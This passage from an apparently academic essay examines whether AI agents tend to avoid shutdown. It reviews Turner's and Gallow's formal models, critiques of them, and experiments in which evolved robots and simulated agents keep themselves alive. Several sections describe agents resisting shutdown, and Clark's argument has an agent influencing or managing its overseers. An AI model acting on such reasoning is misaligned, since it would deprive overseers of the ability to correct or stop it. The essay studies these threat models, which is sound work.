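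Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case we could make agents safe by telling them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can no longer predict the agent's choice by counting states, as the original argument did.

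The second answer seems right for most useful machines. A robot that wants coffee would find nine dreams much alike because none of them contains coffee, but the difference between the kitchen and the garage matters to it. The robot therefore has a reason to stay awake, but that reason comes from what it wants, not from the number of states.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whether an agent with random goals tends to survive can depend on what those goals assign value to. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose that climbing down a ladder is the only one that doesn't lead to death. An agent that assigns random values to the moves themselves picks a fatal one four times out of five. If it assigns them to later outcomes instead, it usually climbs down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that value the moves themselves less worrying,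 but also less useful.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A "world" is a way that everything might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number. Gallow makes three assumptions about these numbers:

- We expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well.
- For each world, her desires are as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
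- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, her desires are equally likely to favour either. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent numbers, each as likely to fall above its average as below it, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. If Sia can either let someone switch her off or stop them, we should expect her to stop them half the time.

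In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow replied that worlds without Sia also get a value, in answer to the objection that a dead agent can't get what it wants, which would make survival the more likely choice. Sia might want to die or wish she had never been born, as people can, and her goal may also be achieved when she isn't around.

Gallow does find three biases, meaning only that some acts have a better than $1/n$ chance of being chosen from $n$ options. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act might lead to several worlds, its expected utility is an average of their values, and averages are less often extreme. Suppose Sia has one act with a certain outcome and two that each depend on a coin toss, and her desires are drawn from a normal distribution. She picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. This bias doesn't clearly favour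 survival because, as Gallow notes, the future may be less predictable with Sia in it if she is very disruptive.

She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she gets whichever she likes better of two worlds. If she changes them, she gets a third world, in which she has new desires and *a*. When the values she assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three.

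The last bias is towards keeping options open. Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if she prefers it to the other nine, which has a probability of one in ten.

Gallow argues that this isn't a bias towards survival, even though an agent that is off makes no more choices. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All but one of her complete plans start with pulling the trigger, so a Sia who chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

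In the game, keeping options open conflicts with staying alive, but only because Sia has to risk her life to get more choices. Normally, shutdown takes away an agent's later choices, so staying on keeps its options open.

### Why Gallow and Turner get different answers

In the four-state example, Gallow's model can also give a three-in-four chance that staying on is better. If Sia stays on and then chooses between the kitchen, the garden and the garage, she compares the best of three worlds with the one in which she is off. But if staying on means a single course of action with fixed consequences, she compares one random value with another, and the odds are even. Turner and colleagues compare the whole sets of futures the agent can steer towards, while Gallow's even odds apply to two particular acts or two complete plans.

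The models also differ in what an agent can care about. In Turner's model, the reward for a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Gallow thinks real agents can care about what they did as well as the outcome. "Coffee delivered with the switch left alone" and "coffee delivered after disabling the switch" are then separate worlds with separate values, and Sia is as likely to dislike tampering with the switch as to like it.

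The count can also change if Sia's goals assign values to what happens after her death. Suppose that before shutting down she could hand her work to any of three successors, each of whom would do something different with it. Shutting down would then give her three options, and staying on would lose its advantage in the four-state example. An agent that can't arrange its succession wouldn't have these options.

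### Whether goals are anything like random

Both calculations assume no knowledge of what the agent wants, but people don't choose a machine's goal at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't give the agent an incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

Thorstad doubts that shuffled values tell us much about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these two outcomes, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. But adding those options hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime, because he learned his values and could not easily have ended up with a shuffled version of them.

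He makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. He argues that modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, so it is implausible that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. He grants that training may include little experience of shutdown requests, and that including more would be safer.

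Training doesn't reliably produce the goal the designer intended, either. Thorstad cites an agent that was supposed to learn to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This goal wasn't random, because collecting keys had gone together with reward during training. To predict whether such agents will avoid shutdown, we would need to know which goals tend to go together with reward, and neither Turner's model nor Gallow's includes a training process.

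In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends the convergence thesis without assuming anything about how likely different goals are. Clark extends the coffee robot argument to every goal that takes time to achieve, which includes a great many of the jobs people would want a capable agent to do.

Clark concedes that this argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. Even so, it is a better basis for Bostrom's claim than counting, if "most goals" means most of the long tasks people give machines. We learn much less from it about most of the goals a mind could have.

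### Changing a goal and promoting a goal

The thesis relies on the idea of a means to an end, which some critics question. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue against the claim that a rational agent will try to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If a chess machine stops caring about chess and takes up gardening, its neglect of chess is no longer irrational.

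They address the preservation of goals rather than survival, but the two are connected. Gallow notes that an agent that wants to keep its desires may resist a shutdown whose purpose is to change them. If rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, the agent has one fewer reason to resist shutdown.

The natural reply to the timing objection is that an agent often chooses now whether its goal will change later. A chess machine deciding whether to press a button that would turn it into a gardener still wants to win at chess. If it predicts that pressing the button will mean fewer wins, it has a reason not to press it. Gallow's calculation about *a* and *b* works this way. The objection is more convincing when a goal lapses without any earlier decision to let it go. It is also hard to apply to survival, because an agent deciding whether to allow its own shutdown still has its goal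 when it decides.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he examines accounts based on probability and on fit. On a probabilistic account, whether survival promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. For example, a coffee-fetching robot that stays on makes coffee more likely than if it shut down with nobody else around to fetch it, but less likely than if it handed the job to a faster robot.

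This is a fair objection to the statement that survival "increases the chances" of achieving most goals. It is a weaker objection to the formal arguments, which compare the expected value of each of the agent's options, including handing over to a faster robot if that is possible.

### Agents with several goals

Thorstad's objection that agents have more than one goal applies to the counting arguments as well as to the coffee robot. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent might pass up a chance to survive for similar reasons.

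As evidence that AI systems can recognise competing aims, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asking whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, explaining that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. The answer shows that the model can name a competing aim, but is weak evidence of how it would weigh that aim when acting.

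Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an agent might take small steps to avoid shutdown but refuse to take drastic ones. They compare it to a state, which may seek power without trying to obliterate its rivals, partly because it may give some weight to the welfare of people who live elsewhere.

An agent with several goals still has a reason to survive. If it wants to fetch coffee, tend a garden and help its neighbours, being switched off hinders all three. That reason is outweighed only if another goal gives the agent a strong enough reason not to stay on, or not to take the steps needed to stay on.

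Clark argues that concern for human welfare may not be enough to stop an agent from trying to avoid shutdown. The agent could make shutdown less likely without hurting anyone, for instance by making itself indispensable or by influencing the people who could order it. Even if influencing those people harmed them, the harm would hardly affect the total if the agent's goal adds up the welfare of the whole population. In a population of 8 billion, 80 overseers make up one part in 100 million.

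The calculation depends on what the agent cares about besides total welfare. If it also objects to manipulating people, or wants to do what they ask, it has a reason to leave its overseers alone however few they are. One of Clark's conditions is that the agent sees no corrective value in human oversight. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose that help by managing them, and this loss doesn't depend on how many overseers there are.

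## Robots that evolved to recharge without being scored for it

The arguments from goals describe an agent that can predict how shutdown would interfere with its goals. A robot can also come to protect its own operation without predicting anything, if an experimenter keeps copying the controllers that happen to do so. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) evolved neural networks to drive a small wheeled robot. After 240 generations, the best network took the robot back to a charging area just before its battery ran out, although the fitness function gave no points for charging.

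### The robot and its score

The robot was a Khepera, 55 mm across and 30 mm high, with a wheel on each side. Eight infrared sensors detected nearby objects. Two of them also measured ambient light, and a sensor under the body distinguished black floor from grey. The robot drove around a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm in a dark room. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, and the floor within about 8 cm of it was black.

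Floreano and Mondada simulated the robot's battery to save time. The Khepera's own battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so with it the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days. The robot drew its actual power through a cable. A full simulated charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black floor refilled it instantly. The robot's "life" ended when the simulated battery was empty, or after 150 steps at most.

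Each controller was a network with twelve inputs (one of them the battery level), five hidden units and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The hidden units also received their own previous values, which gave the network a short memory. A list of 102 numbers specified the whole network. These numbers stayed fixed during a controller's life, so the controllers did not learn. The 100 controllers of a generation took turns in the same physical robot.

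At each step off the black floor, the robot earned

$$V(1-i),$$

where $V$ measures how fast the wheels turn and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot nears an object. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a robot scored well by moving fast and keeping away from walls. Steps on the black floor earned nothing. The computer added up the score over the robot's life and divided the total by 150. Floreano and Mondada point out that a robot could do reasonably well by simply spinning in the middle of the arena.

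### Why recharging paid

A robot that never recharged could score on at most 50 steps. Even with a perfect 1 at every step, its fitness would be 50/150, or one third. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest fitness achievable in this arena was about 0.7 rather than 1, which would put the limit for a robot that never recharged at roughly 0.23.

Robots earned no score for steps spent on the black floor, where they recharged. If two robots earn the same average score on every other step, but one dies after 50 steps and the other lives for all 150, the second has the higher fitness as long as it spends fewer than 100 steps on the charger. A robot that recharged clumsily could therefore still outscore an excellent driver that never recharged.

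The behaviour could also evolve gradually. A recharge restores the battery to 50 steps, so it adds as many steps as the robot has used since its last charge. A robot that crossed the black floor by chance at step 30 would live to step 80, and could score almost 60% more than one that missed it.

By the same arithmetic, a robot does better if it returns to recharge late. A robot that recharges every 45 steps needs three visits to reach step 150. One that recharges every 10 steps needs ten, and it gains no fitness during the steps each visit uses up. The safest policy was to stay on the black floor, where the battery was always full, but a robot that did so would have survived to the limit with a fitness of 0. An agent that maximised only its time alive, as in one of Altman's formulas, would have stayed there.

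Dividing by 150 mattered too. If Floreano and Mondada had divided each total by the number of steps the robot lived, a robot that drove well for 50 steps and died would have matched one that drove equally well for 150. Recharging would then have been a slight disadvantage, because it included steps that earned no fitness. With the fixed divisor, a longer life could raise a robot's score but never lower it, although no term in the fitness function measured survival. The formal argument about positive rewards follows the same logic, but here the robot didn't need to know that living longer could raise its score.

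### What evolved

Floreano and Mondada left the robot running for ten days and went into the dark room only to replace burnt-out bulbs. Fitness rose steadily, and the best robots lived longer as the generations passed. In roughly the last 90 generations, they also spent less time on the charger.

They then tested the best controller of the final generation. The robot started on the black floor, left quickly, drove across the arena at nearly full speed, and returned with about a tenth of its charge remaining, enough for about five more steps. It stayed there only long enough to turn round. Its route varied, but it usually turned three or four times at the walls before heading for the corner.

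In another test they placed the robot at four spots equally far from the charger, once with a full battery and once with enough charge for at most six steps. The robot avoided the black floor when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. The light and the walls were the same both times, so the battery reading must have changed how the robot responded to them.

When Floreano and Mondada switched the lamps off, the robot drove and turned much as before until its battery ran low. It then spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, probably looking for the light. They infer from this and the normal runs that the robot begins to head for the charging area at about a third of full charge.

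One hidden unit seems to have been especially important. Its activation stayed low while the robot drove around, except for a couple of steps after each turn, and climbed steadily from the moment the battery became critical until the robot reached the charger. The unit's activation also varied with location. Floreano and Mondada held the feedback from the hidden units at its average value, placed the robot at regularly spaced points, and recorded the unit's activation at each. The results formed a rough map of the arena, which changed with the direction the robot was facing. With the robot stationary, the map looked much the same at full and low charge, so the unit's response to the battery appeared only while the robot was driving.

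The robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, mostly by millimetres, though it could reach the charger from those places if it was already moving. A second run with different starting numbers did as well as the first after 150 generations.

Obstacles caused much more trouble. When Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles in the arena from the first generation, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles only after the robots had evolved to recharge helped a little, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots still reached the charger from very few starting positions. The advantage of recharging was as large as before, since a robot that never recharged was still limited to a third of the possible score, but evolution didn't find a controller that could gain it. An incentive to survive therefore isn't enough to predict self-preserving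 behaviour unless the search can also find a way to survive.

### A goal or a habit

Predators aren't necessary for self-preserving behaviour, since the Khepera robot had none. It was enough that its battery ran down and that it stopped scoring when the battery was empty. This fits Zador and LeCun's view that survival behaviour comes from selection, but it weakens the reassurance they draw from that view, because Floreano and Mondada selected for an ordinary task, driving fast while avoiding walls, and got a robot that kept itself running.

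They go further and call straight driving, finding the charger and returning on time "sub-goals created by the agent itself". That would make recharging an instrumental goal, but the robot couldn't have chosen it for the sake of a higher score, because it had no access to its score. Recharging evolved because robots that did it scored higher and were selected, which didn't require any robot to compare recharging with not recharging.

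"Habit" is therefore the better word, provided it doesn't suggest a fixed routine. The robot took different routes from different places and did opposite things at the same place depending on its charge. Floreano and Mondada are right that this is more than a fixed response to what the sensors detect. But a rule such as "when the battery is low, turn towards the light and drive" would produce most of this behaviour, and with no light to find it would produce something like the circling seen in the dark. The hidden unit whose activation rises as the battery drains could be part of this rule. It tracks the present charge, as hunger tracks an empty stomach, and nothing in the tests suggests that it represents the robot's future existence.

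A better test would make the black floor drain the battery instead of filling it. The robot has a battery sensor, so it could detect the change. If it went to the corner in order to keep driving, it should stop going there after a visit or two. A robot with only the habit would keep returning until it ran out of charge, and this seems more likely for a network whose connections never change. Another test would tell the robot how many steps remained in its life. With 10 steps left and enough charge for 12, it would gain nothing by recharging, so a robot that recharged in order to keep driving would skip the visit. The Khepera had no clock, so it couldn't have taken this test.

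Either test works only if the robot adjusts before any new selection takes place. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano put a population of these recharging robots into changed surroundings and found that it readapted very rapidly without losing what it had already acquired. This is evidence about how quickly selection can adjust a habit, not about whether any single robot knew what the charger was for.

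### Evolution without a fitness function

Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment with no fitness function, by copying the robots that lived longest. That would in effect make survival the score. Later researchers instead had each agent die or reproduce depending on its own energy level.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Robots as models of evolving systems*, put 50 physical robots on a board of coloured lights about 4 metres square. The light counts as food, and it dims around any robot that stays in one place. Robots that fail to escape a dark patch "die", and live robots can revive a dead one by sending it copies of their genes. The robots evolve without being scored, but the rule that makes them move towards brighter light is built into the hardware, and only its sensitivity to each colour evolves. The experiment therefore helps explain how populations survive, but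 it offers little evidence about where an individual's survival behaviour comes from.

Simulations can leave more to evolution. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, by Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, combined learning within a lifetime with evolution of the reward function. Kanagawa and Doya later let the whole reward function evolve in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024). Their agents are discs that push themselves around a flat world and eat by touching food. They use energy constantly, and moving uses more. An agent with no energy left has about a 1% chance of dying at every step, and old age adds to the risk. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child, which takes 40% of the parent's energy.

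Each agent learns by reinforcement during its life, with the reward

$$r_t = w_{food}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{act}\, |a_t|,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items it eats at step $t$ and $|a_t|$ is how hard it drives its motors. A child inherits the two weights, $w_{food}$ and $w_{act}$, with small random changes. It doesn't inherit anything its parent learned. Evolution therefore sets what an agent finds rewarding, and the agent has to work out for itself how to get it.

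The weights started near 0 and could range from −10 to 10. After about ten million steps, the food weight was positive in nearly every agent in all five runs, and usually above 4. No one had programmed the agents to value food, but those that happened to find it rewarding learned to look for it, lived longer and had more children.

The weight for movement was less predictable. In three runs it became slightly negative, which saves energy, as tiredness might. In the other two it became strongly positive, so these agents were rewarded for using energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food, though it makes experienced ones waste energy.

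More strangely, in a world with both normal food and poison that drained energy, most runs evolved a positive reward for eating the poison. The reward for normal food was larger, and the populations survived. But a reward for something that brought agents closer to death is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection gives agents a general wish to live. Selection gave these agents a strong taste for the food that mattered most and let their other tastes drift.

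The reward has no term for survival, and a starving agent gets the same reward for a meal as a well-fed one. An agent that could foresee starvation would still have an instrumental reason to avoid it, but Kanagawa and Doya didn't test whether their agents could. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which the agents also face predators.

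What evolved depended on how hard it was to stay alive. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents lived for an average of about 120,700 steps, versus 6,300 in the standard arena, and the food weight rarely became large. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that abundant food weakens selection and can stop evolution. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that when lives are 19 times longer, the same ten million steps contain far fewer generations. Doubling the basic cost of living in the standard arena killed off nine out of ten populations within about a million steps.

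### Journeys inland in the Kempner simulations

The largest experiments of this kind come from Harvard's Kempner Institute. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. The agents received no reward and did not learn during their lives. Each had its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, and each child inherited its parent's network with random changes.

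An agent needs water and energy to live, and must collect spare "biomass" before it can produce a child. If it overspends a vital resource, its health falls quickly, and it dies when its health reaches zero. Otherwise, it eventually dies of old age. Whatever it was carrying drops onto the cell where it died.

In the beach world, half sea and half land, this last rule gradually starves the population in the water. Agents wander out of the water, fail to find their way back and die of thirst, leaving their biomass on the sand. Over time most of the biomass ends up on land, out of reach of the agents still in the water. In one typical run, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

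Other populations had a compass that told each agent which way it was facing. Some of these agents evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass that their dead ancestors had left there, and return to the water before they died. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as having emerged when the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times:

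| World size in cells | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Every agent in these runs was under the same pressure to get back to the water, but hardly any population without a compass evolved a way to do it. As with the Khepera's obstacles, the pressure to survive produced the behaviour only where a workable solution could evolve.

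Larger worlds also helped. According to Aaron Walsman, who led the study, a large population is less likely to die out from an early accident, so useful behaviour has more time to become established (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, the institute's own account of the work). Four large worlds also did better than 64 small ones with the same total area and number of starting agents, so the advantage doesn't come simply from having more agents to try things out.

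The return trip probably relies on simple rules. On an island, or on a strip of land with sea on both sides, an agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water. All eight populations with a compass survived in these two worlds. No such rule works around a lake or along a channel, and three of eight populations died out there. The agents have no memory, so they can't remember where they left the water. They sense their own water, energy and health, which would let them turn back when supplies run low, much as the Khepera did.

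Nothing could attack the agents on the beach, so here too long-range survival behaviour evolved without predators. In separate ocean runs, Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents an attack that killed any agent in the nine cells in front of them. Agents with vision used it in only about 1.5% of their actions and made roughly three kills for every four attacks. Attackers could benefit from killing because dead agents left food behind. The evidence that agents learned to escape is weaker. Agents that could see almost never formed the dense clusters that blind ones did, which Bejjani and colleagues say may mean that the sighted agents evolved to avoid each other.

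Even without a reward, agents in these worlds are under pressure to survive. An agent that dies before it has gathered enough energy to reproduce leaves no descendants, so selection acts on survival more directly than it did in Lausanne, where the Khepera's survival mattered only because it allowed more driving. Selection doesn't act on survival alone, though. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, a 2024 simulation in which energy also governs life and reproduction, agents evolved to feed their relatives.

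## The view that an agent must maintain itself to be an agent

On the constitutive view of agency, a system has goals of its own only if it has to maintain itself. Self-preservation would then be part of being an agent, and would not need a separate explanation such as a long task to finish, a battery to recharge or a predator to avoid.

Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig uses the more usual definition of an agent, which requires only sensing and acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote this definition in *Defining Agency* and find it too loose. They ask, for example, whether a Khepera, the type of robot that Floreano and Mondada used, is an agent just because it can move around an arena.

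### Organisms that produce themselves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that living things were distinguished by self-production, which they called "autopoiesis". A cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own parts, including the membrane around it. The membrane keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue, and the reactions repair the membrane.

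This account describes how a cell lasts but doesn't give it a goal. Varela and Andreas Weber later argued that autopoiesis has a purpose built into it. The philosopher Hans Jonas had reasoned similarly. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to continue existing, and Jonas concluded that being is the "intrinsic goal" of metabolism. On this view, things can go well or badly for a cell by a standard that no observer chose.

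The argument depends on the step from "the cell will fall apart unless these reactions happen" to "these reactions ought to happen, for the cell's sake". Barrett asks whether this brings real purpose back into biology or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why there appears to be purpose. The doubt seems reasonable, because a candle flame also goes out unless it keeps drawing in wax and air, and few people think it burns for its own sake.

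Ezequiel Di Paolo's version requires adaptivity, which means that the system detects when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts to turn back. This excludes a candle flame, which does nothing about a shortage of wax. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments as extensions of Maturana and Varela's theory, and perhaps even departures from it.

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency. A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively change how it interacts with them, and do so according to a norm that comes from its own organisation. A person with a Parkinson's tremor fails the third condition because they produce the movement but it doesn't serve any norm of theirs. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second because it benefits but its mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three.

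The formal definition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. These can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, so a machine could in principle qualify without being alive. The agent's actions have to help maintain only some of its processes. This weakens the link to survival, because a smoking habit, for instance, can sustain itself through craving and relief while it shortens the smoker's life.

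### Friston's free energy principle

In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from physics and offers what he calls a heuristic proof that any system meeting two conditions will appear to maintain itself.

One condition is a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of the system from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. A cell membrane is an example. A candle flame has no blanket, because moving gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once.

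The system must also be ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value over a long enough period. Friston treats this share as the probability $p$ of finding the system in that state. The "surprise" of a state is $-\ln p$. If an animal's temperature is in its normal range 90% of the time, being in that range has a surprise of about 0.1. A range it occupies 1% of the time has a surprise of about 4.6.

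Free energy is surprise plus a second term:

$$F = -\ln p(v) + D_{KL}\left[\,q(\psi)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid v)\,\right].$$

Here $v$ stands for the internal and blanket states, $\psi$ for the external states, and $q$ for the guess about the outside that the internal states encode. The second term measures how far this guess is from the correct probabilities. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. A system can reduce free energy by improving its guess or by acting to bring about less surprising states.

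Friston argues that, under his two conditions, the internal states and the states that act on the outside tend on average towards the states the system occupies most often. They therefore appear to reduce free energy. He and others had previously argued that living things must minimise free energy because systems that fail to do so can't persist. He calls that argument "somewhat tautological" and reverses it, claiming that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

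To illustrate this, he simulated 128 particles that affected one another only at short range. They settled into a clump whose particles kept moving. He picked out the eight most interconnected particles as the inside and calculated which others formed their blanket. Left alone, this structure kept its shape for the 512 seconds he followed it. It fell apart when he stopped the internal particles, or either part of the blanket, from influencing their neighbours' simulated chemistry.

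Friston's argument shows only that a system that keeps returning to the same states will "appear" to be trying to do so. This is a claim about behaviour, and it doesn't establish that the system wants to survive, either as a means or for its own sake. The ergodic condition is also difficult for anything mortal to meet, because a dead animal never returns to its usual temperature. The condition can hold only roughly, during life, and Friston restricts himself to processes that take seconds to hours.

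He also acknowledges that the universe probably contains uncountably many Markov blankets, and asks whether lifelike behaviour is therefore everywhere. He suggests that the blankets of living things vary unusually little, but a petrified stone varies little too, so he adds that living things act on their surroundings. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that every living system has a Markov blanket, but it doesn't follow that everything with a blanket is alive or has goals.

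### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns bodily needs into a reward that an agent can learn from. In the version by Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, each internal quantity $h_i$, such as energy or temperature, has a set point $h_i^*$. The drive $D$ is the distance of the whole internal state $H_t$ from the set points:

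$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}.$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ control how steeply drive rises as the body gets further out of balance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

With $m = n = 2$, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 4 units short of energy and 3 units too cold has a drive of $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$. A meal worth 3 units of energy lowers this to $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.2$, so the reward is about 1.8. If the animal were at the right temperature, the same meal would lower its drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. Cold therefore makes food less rewarding, which matches experiments in which one unmet need weakens the appetite for whatever satisfies another. A meal of 10 units would leave the cold animal 6 units above its energy set point and raise its drive to 6.7. The reward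 would be about −1.7, so the animal would learn not to overeat.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to balance as it can. If $D_0$ is the drive at the start and $D_1, D_2, \dots$ are the drives after each step, the total discounted reward is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots).$$

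The agent can't change $D_0$, so when $\gamma$ is below 1, it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its deviations.

An agent with this reward has to discount future rewards at least slightly to look after itself. Suppose one plan takes the drive from 5 to 2 to 0, and another takes it from 5 to 9 to 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are 4.8 and 4.1, so the agent prefers the first plan. At a discount factor of 1, both total 5 because the later fall fully offsets the earlier rise, and the agent is indifferent between the plans even if no real body could survive a drive of 9. The coffee robot, by contrast, had a stronger reason to survive when it discounted the future less.

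The proof compares only plans that end at the set point, so it assumes the agent survives to reach it. Under the same formula, an agent already at its set point has $D_0 = 0$, and nothing it does can bring its total above 0. Getting one unit hungry and then eating earns $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$. If being off means a reward of 0, as in the model of Martin and colleagues, a well-fed agent would do slightly better to be switched off, though a hungry one has a reason to stay on until it has eaten. A designer who wanted the agent always to avoid shutdown would have to penalize it or count being off as a large deviation.

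Keramati and Gutkin's model explains some behaviour that looks like foresight. In one experiment, researchers gave rats ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers presented the cue without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Their simulated agent likewise learned to warm itself when it saw the cue. A learned link between a cue and an action is enough to produce this behaviour, so the agent does not need to represent its own future to prepare for a threat in this way.

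Simulated agents also avoided extreme states without first finding out how bad they were. Each started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit closer or further away per trial. One agent never went beyond 40 units in a million trials, and the furthest any of 100,000 agents got in 1,500 trials was 61 units. An agent taking single steps is likely to turn back before it has gone far, and once a step outwards has brought a penalty, the agent is less likely to repeat that step. This works less well where one action can be fatal, such as stepping off a cliff.

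Real animals don't always follow the needs of their bodies. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but not for the same amount put straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much an outcome will help, which could also explain why they seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. If so, the animal is pursuing a sometimes mistaken sign of what its body needs.

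### Machines with vulnerable bodies

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to build needs of this kind into machines. In their 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they observe that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal". Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their view that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide the behaviour that preserves it.

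This proposal is a recommendation to designers, who would not need it if intelligence already brought self-preservation with it. Man and Damasio say that today's robots lack feelings and that nobody has designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. The proposal fits better with the view that someone or something has to build survival-seeking into an agent.

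Later simulations show what agents with such needs can learn. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) calls a body vulnerable if the agent becomes less able to look after it as its condition declines. For example, a robot whose motors weaken as its battery drains would have the most trouble reaching its charger when it most needed to.

In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a simulated agent had to find two resources and keep its internal level of each near a set point. After about 6,000 iterations it was just beginning to keep one level near its set point, and by 8,000 the other was approaching its set point too. With more training, the agent went straight to the resources with little exploration. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same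 kind of reward to feeding over longer periods.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this research, argues that combining the two lets biological agents learn complex survival strategies. The 2024 result supports a modest version of that claim. But that agent was rewarded for maintaining its internal balance, so the recharging robot is better evidence that survival behaviour can emerge without being rewarded.

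### Whether a guided missile has a goal

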